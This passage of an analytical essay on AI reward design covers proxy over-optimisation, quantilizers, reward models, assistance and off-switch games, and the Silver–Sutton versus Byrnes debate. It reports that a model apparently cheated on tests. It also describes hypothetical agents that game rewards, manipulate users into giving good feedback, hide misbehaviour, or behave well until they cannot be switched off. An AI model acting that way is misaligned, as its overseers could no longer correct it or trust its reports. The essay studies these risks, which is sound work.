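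Many proxies still work well because nobody optimises them very hard. The curves Gao and colleagues found all rise before they fall, and most of the improvement comes early. In the invented example, choosing from six answers gives 74 per cent of the gain from choosing from 147. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem shows that almost every proxy can be hacked, wrote in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote deliberately imperfect rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

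This is a good defence of a manager who glances at the hard-braking count once a month, but it is weaker when a capable AI system is maximising the measure. A better model may find high-scoring policies that an older one would have missed, even if the designer has changed nothing. Gao and colleagues found evidence against this worry, since a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. But they compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, and Sol's behaviour suggests that capable models can find faults in a test that its designers missed.

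Good results under moderate optimisation may also give little warning of later failure. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* adds that tests before release are insufficient for an algorithm that changes its own surroundings. For example, a trial of a new way to rank posts can't show what people will write once they have learned which posts the ranking promotes.

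### Keeping the pressure down

Aouad and colleagues describe a consensus among researchers that training should keep a model within a fixed divergence of a trusted one. This also limits how much the model can improve. By their formula, a divergence of 2 allows an improvement of at most 2σ, and an improvement of 4σ requires a divergence of at least 8.

This limit does little to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a taxi's trusted policy runs a particular red light once in a million times, and a new policy runs it once in a thousand. The new policy's divergence from the trusted one at that junction is only 0.006, about 3 per cent of the divergence from choosing the better of two answers. A limit loose enough to allow any useful improvement could easily allow this change too.

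A *quantilizer*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, restricts optimisation more directly. It picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of what a trusted policy might do. No action can then be more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, so the taxi would run the red light at most once in 100,000 times. But a quantilizer will seldom find a very good solution that the trusted policy would almost never try. The protection also weakens if the taxi applies the rule separately to each decision, because a disaster that takes five bad decisions in a row could become up to 100,000 times as likely.

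The company could instead let the optimiser choose from 20 policies that engineers have already tested for safety. The optimiser then cannot pick an untested policy, but the taxi may still face situations that the tests did not cover, and it can never do better than the best of the 20.

Stopping early is simpler, but it requires knowing when to stop, and the proxy's score is no guide because it is still rising at that point. In the invented example, a designer who thinks β is 0.25 will stop at d = 2. If β is really 0.5, all of the gain will have disappeared by then. Stopping at d = 1 would achieve three quarters of the possible gain if β is 0.25 and all of it if β is 0.5, so it makes sense to stop well before the estimated peak. Gao and colleagues found that penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early, with no further benefit, though they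 warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Using several reward models can help when their faults differ. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of bad answers will together miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if they miss the same ones. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which groups of reward models, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced over-optimisation. In one of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that such groups do not eliminate reward hacking. Groups also take more computing power than a single model, and a pessimistic score may reject good answers just because they are unusual.

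A check works best if it measures something the training doesn't reward, as the expert testers' impressions did for GPT-4o. Once developers train a model to pass a check, the check becomes another proxy. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated openly, because this suggested OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It says ruling this out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

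## Learning the objective, and revising it as the world changes

Designers often can't write down what they want, but people can still recognise it. A taxi company has no formula for considerate driving, but its passengers can watch clips of two drives and pick the more considerate one. A machine can learn an objective from choices like these.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that gives each clip or answer a score, r. To fit the scores to people's choices, developers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

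P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the model scores clip A at 1.2 and clip B at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a passenger will choose A. She chooses B, which makes the loss −ln 0.27 = 1.31. It would have been 0.31 if she had chosen A. Training reduces the loss by raising B's score and lowering A's. If one step moves B to 0.57 and A to 0.83, the predicted chance of her choosing B rises to 43 per cent.

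The same network scores every clip, so training it on some comparisons also changes the scores of clips that nobody has compared. A modest number of comparisons can therefore produce an objective that covers millions of cases, but a policy trained hard enough to maximise the scores will end up with behaviour that the network scores too highly.

Only the differences between scores matter, and their size depends on how consistently people choose. If 90 per cent of people choose A over B, the best-fitting difference is ln 9, or about 2.2, and if 99 per cent do, it is about 4.6. Suppose 99 per cent of passengers prefer a clean windscreen to a slightly dirty one, but only 90 per cent choose the safer of two overtaking manoeuvres. The dirt will then lower the score more than the extra danger does. The formula assumes that people choose less consistently when two options are closer in value, but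 their choices may also vary because the options are hard to judge or because people disagree with each other.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

A designer who does write a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should therefore treat the function as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in the light of the situations she designed it for. The robot considers many possible true rewards, w, and applies Bayes' rule:

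P(w | stated reward, training environment) ∝ P(stated reward | w, training environment) × P(w)

The first term on the right rests on the assumption that a designer who really wants w is more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour, as judged by w, in the training environment.

Suppose a designer tests a taxi on dry roads and penalises it one point per minute. Whether she thinks driving through a flood deserves a penalty of 0 or 100 points makes no difference on dry roads, so her reward function is no evidence either way. If the taxi initially assigned a 1 per cent probability to the 100-point penalty, that probability stays the same.

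One day the underpass floods. Driving through it takes 10 minutes and the detour takes 15. The underpass has an expected score of −10 − 0.01 × 100 = −11, which beats the detour's −15, so a taxi that maximised its expected score would drive into the water. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over possible rewards amounts to using the average reward, which discards the uncertainty the robot has worked out. Their robot instead picks the plan with the best worst case. The worst case is −110 for the underpass and −15 for the detour, so the taxi takes the detour.

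If the test roads had included floods and the designer had still not penalised them, the taxi could have inferred that she probably didn't mind.

The researchers tested the method on simulated maps of dirt and grass, to which they later added lava. The designer's reward did not cover lava, and in the harder tests the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The robot using the method still entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known types. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. Relying on the sorted types also made it harder for the robot using the method to work out what the designer might have wanted and how uncertain to be about it.

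This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Its choice can depend on what it compares each plan with. If it compares every plan with staying still, it will move only when moving is better under every reward it considers. The method also needs the possible rewards to include one close to the true reward. The researchers expect that the robot will need to ask the designer further questions.

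### A robot that asks first

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an *assistance game* as one in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible goals and updates them as it watches her. Because they share the reward, both benefit when she teaches and the robot learns, so neither activity needs a separate reward.

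*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very small case in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose a robot taxi could take a bumpy track to save time. Its model assigns a 60 per cent chance that the passenger would value this at 10 and a 40 per cent chance that she would value it at −10. Staying on the road is worth 0.

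| What the taxi does | If she would like the track | If she would hate it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the track | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Stays on the road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks her | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The taxi should ask, because her answer lets it avoid the bad outcome without giving up the good one. The paper proves that if the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her. For the same reason, a robot has an incentive not to disable its off switch, since her reaching for it means that the robot's plan was probably a mistake.

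The result is weaker when people make mistakes. If the passenger gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so the taxi should stop asking once e exceeds 0.4. If the taxi were 95 per cent sure that she would like the track, acting would be worth 9 and asking 9.5 − 10e, so it should overrule anyone who is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. Overruling people is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot can also be wrong when it is confident.

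*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite danger, that a robot that is too uncertain will defer too often to be much use. A designer therefore has to give the robot a suitable amount of doubt, which it may lose too soon if it learns from faulty evidence.

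Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained a program to help build houses in the block-building game Minecraft without seeing the plans, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses possible. The program gained a point for each correct change to a block and lost a point for each incorrect one. A standard learning method learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong. A method that predicts the goal separately from choosing what to do worked better.

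| | Builder's actions | Share of house completed | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated builder alone | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| With AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

The assistant also reduced the number of actions real people needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

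This is good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals. But the builders had a definite house to copy, and the assistant had practised on houses from the same collection. Someone redesigning her kitchen may not know what she wants until she sees it. The task is harder still with several people, because some may gain by misleading the robot about their preferences (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, 2020).

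The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a robot should infer from an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done in other circumstances. For example, a taxi can learn a great deal from "hurry" if the passenger says it only in emergencies, but almost nothing if she says it on every trip.

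### Goals and mistakes that look the same

Anna always leaves for the airport three hours early. An observer could explain this in several ways:

| What Anna wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To be sure of catching her flight | Well |
| To spend as little time at the airport as possible | Badly, because she overestimates the traffic |
| To miss her flight | So badly that she always does the opposite of what would help |
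| Nothing in particular | By habit, whatever her goals |

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a *planner* as a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. They prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner turns the first into the second, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

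Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best choice unchanged. Other ambiguity disappears with more observation. A passenger who takes the motorway might like its speed or its smooth surface, and watching her when the motorway is jammed would help show which. But this works only if the observer knows how well she plans. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer can already predict everything a person will do, so in their analysis more data can't help.

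The paper's main result is that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, doesn't help here. It measures the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Given a program for Anna's behaviour, a few more lines are enough to define a reward of 1 for whatever she does and a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. This empty explanation is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Somebody who pursues a goal well also behaves exactly like somebody who pursues its opposite and always makes the worst possible choice, and these two explanations have nearly the same length because reversing a goal takes little extra code.

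Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complicated, because it has to specify the strength of each of a person's biases. They offer this as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because the measure of simplicity depends on which language is used.

We could settle the matter with *normative assumptions*, which state what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. The Bradley–Terry formula already contains one, that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. This rules out the theory that Anna wants to miss her flight. However, it would also lead us to interpret a consistent mistake as a preference. If she overestimates the traffic every time, and so arrives early, we would infer that she likes waiting at the airport.

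To correct this, a designer could assume that Anna's beliefs about traffic are wrong by a measured amount, or that her later regrets are evidence of her mistakes. With either assumption, the designer could infer much of the rest from data. But neither assumption follows from her behaviour, and people disagree about such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

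The theorem means that a machine can't learn everything about what people want just by watching them. Somebody has to supply the starting assumptions, much as somebody has to choose the weights in an ordinary objective function. The task isn't hopeless, since people guess each other's goals fairly well every day.

### When the world changes, and when people do

If a bridge closes, a taxi needs a new route, but its passenger still wants the same things. If she gets carsick, her preferences change. And if the taxi shows her advertisements for scenic drives until she enjoys slow trips, it has changed the preferences it is supposed to serve.

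A taxi with a fixed objective can handle the closed bridge as long as it keeps learning. Sutton and Khurram Javed argue that the world will always contain more than an agent can model, so the agent should never stop learning. A learned reward function is also a model, so if they are right, it will keep getting some new cases wrong. This is a good reason to revise objectives, but it doesn't show which revisions are improvements.

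Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study that question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant cannot follow both instructions.

Their model adds a person's state of mind to the usual description of the world. Each state of mind has its own reward function, and the AI system's actions can move the person from one to another. In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values this at −100 at first, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he values it at 100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and that the system has three steps:

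| Whose judgement counts | Nothing, three times | Conspiracy theories, three times |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 0 | 300 |
| Bob's at the start | 0 | −300 |

The first two objectives favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare the first to a recommender system that maximises engagement over time, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare the second to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. They acknowledge that both comparisons are simplified.

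Using Bob's initial judgement can stop him from changing his mind, although it looks safer. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one. This approach can also push people towards lives they will dislike. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him writing poetry.

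Looking less far ahead sometimes helps. If it looked only one step ahead, a system that counted Bob's judgement at each step would leave him alone, because influencing him would lose it 100 points and the benefits would come too late to count. But short-sightedness can encourage bad influence. Clickbait gets attention today but loses a website its readers' trust later, and only a system that looks further ahead would take that loss into account.

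Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. One of the cautious objectives allows a policy only if every reward function the person might come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system therefore does nothing.

These small invented examples show that the objectives can fail, but not how often they do. Suppose the system instead gives piano lessons to a child who hates practising now and will be glad of it later. The numbers could be the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right objective. As with Anna's mistakes, somebody has to judge which changes are legitimate.

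### Silver and Sutton's two levels

In their 2025 book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose an objective that changes with its user. They think developers rely too much on experts who judge an AI system's action before anyone has seen its consequences. A system trained this way can't discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure an action's consequences. For example, a report from someone who ate a cake is better evidence of its taste than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

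The world has many such signals, including exam results, heart rates, profits and energy use. Silver and Sutton repeat the claim that maximising any one of them might be enough to produce broad intelligence, but accept that this doesn't seem to give users a system they can steer. They therefore sketch a two-level reward. At the lower level, the agent maximises a combination of measured signals. At the upper level, a neural network chooses that combination to suit the user's goal and adjusts it in response to the user's feedback.

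For example, a user might ask for help getting fitter. The network starts with weights of 0.8 on steps walked and 0.2 on sleep, each scored out of ten. A strenuous plan scores 9 for steps and 4 for sleep, which gives 8.0, and a gentler one scores 6 and 8, which gives 6.4, so the agent recommends the strenuous plan. After a week the user reports that she is exhausted, and the network changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6. The strenuous plan now scores 6.0 and the gentler one 7.2, so the agent switches. It can then pursue the revised objective for weeks using measurements alone.

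With this approach, nobody has to get the weights right the first time, and the objective can follow changes in what the user wants. But the user can correct only the problems she notices, and the network can't take account of anything that nobody measures. In the three-step example, feedback from Bob would also soon favour conspiracy theories.

### Byrnes's objection

Steve Byrnes makes a more severe criticism in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but thinks the rewards they propose would make it dangerous. A fitness agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing her to exercise. An agent meant to help someone learn Spanish could bribe or threaten the examiner.

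Byrnes thinks the upper level doesn't help if every combination of signals has faults like these. He compares a set of 100 signals to a "100-dimensional snake pit", where a clever way of choosing is useless because all the options are bad. Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that the user's feedback can count as the agent's single overall reward. Byrnes replies that the agent could then force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

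Developers already correct faulty rewards by watching what an agent does, switching it off, and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to make companies a lot of money. He thinks it will fail when an agent is good enough at planning to foresee the correction and prevent it, perhaps by behaving well until nobody can switch it off.

Silver had offered a partial answer in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, saying that a system that set out to make as many paperclips as possible would notice that it was causing people distress and change its goal before it did serious damage. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed a lot of research. Byrnes responds that an agent rewarded for an absence of distress signals could suppress them.

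A commenter on the post raised a different objection, that faulty rewards may hold back abilities too. If agents learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, developers will have to solve the problem before they can build anything extremely capable. Byrnes answered with the example of a person who presses a reward button only once she is sure that the work has succeeded. An agent could learn to earn her a billion dollars this way, because she could check her bank account before pressing the button. The reward would work until the agent became able to seize the button. The commenter thought that an agent capable of such ambitious work would probably already have had the chance to seize it, so its good behaviour would be encouraging. The commenter also thought that people could check alignment research fairly easily, while Byrnes thought that an agent could earn its reward with convincing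 but wrong arguments.

Byrnes's objection is strongest against an agent that can overpower or thoroughly deceive its user, and he does not claim that such an agent exists. For weaker agents, the two-level reward might well improve on a fixed formula. But nothing in the proposal would keep the user's corrections effective as the agent became more capable. Some problems could also start well before an agent became that powerful. For example, a fitness coach could make its user more satisfied by gently persuading her to expect less of herself.

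In an assistance game, by contrast, the agent tries to achieve what the person wants and treats her feedback only as evidence about that. If it forced her to press "good", it would learn nothing, provided that it could tell from its model of people that the press was forced. This removes the motive that Byrnes describes, but the agent's safety then depends on the assumptions about human behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann showed it can't learn from observation alone.

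### Putting the criteria into words

Byrnes also remarks that designers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language, though this is less true now that a reward function can include a language model that reads written instructions. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model compares answers using a list of written principles, and developers use its choices for training.

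A written criterion can cover cases that its author never listed. Someone who writes "do not endanger other road users" doesn't need to mention cyclists, floods or festivals, as long as the judge understands what she means. A formula that counts hard braking can't account for dangers that don't involve hard braking.

The criteria still have to be converted into a number before they can be used to train a model, and either the judge or the scoring rule can introduce errors. In *EvoIdeator*, written criteria helped improve a model's research proposals without a formula for feasibility, but the published scoring rule could rank a worse proposal above a perfect one. The experiment was small, and the judge was also a model, so the gain may partly reflect the judge's biases.

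Byrnes considers this kind of reward in a footnote and says that putting a second learning system inside the reward may change the form of gaming but won't eliminate it. That seems right, since a model that can't alter a sensor may still learn which phrases persuade a judge that a method is feasible. Written criteria do make such failures easier to argue about, because a person can read the criterion and the proposal and disagree with the score.

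### One objective or one training signal

All these systems turn what people want into numbers at some point, but that doesn't prove a single objective is enough. The number used to adjust a program during training may differ from the standard by which people judge the results. In *EvoIdeator*, anyone can tell from the written priorities that ranking the worse proposal higher is a mistake. The score used as the training signal did not match the objective.

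The agent's own goal may differ from both. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug, even though it would be highly rewarding, because they have learned to value other things. Similarly, a program trained on one signal may end up pursuing something else.

An assistance game has a single objective, which stays the same while the robot learns about it. A fixed reward model also defines a single objective, though it may be a poor match for what people want. The fitness agent is a less clear case. Its first set of weights ranks the strenuous plan above the gentle one and its second set does the reverse, so neither set is the objective for the whole period. If the user's feedback is the real objective, as Silver and Sutton's footnote suggests, the agent has a single objective, but it could satisfy that objective by changing the user's mind.

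When people can revise the criteria, the system has a single training signal at any moment, but nobody has specified a single objective for it. If people's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some function still ranks every possible history, including the revisions they might make. But to train a system on that function, a developer would have to know in advance which revisions people would be right to make.
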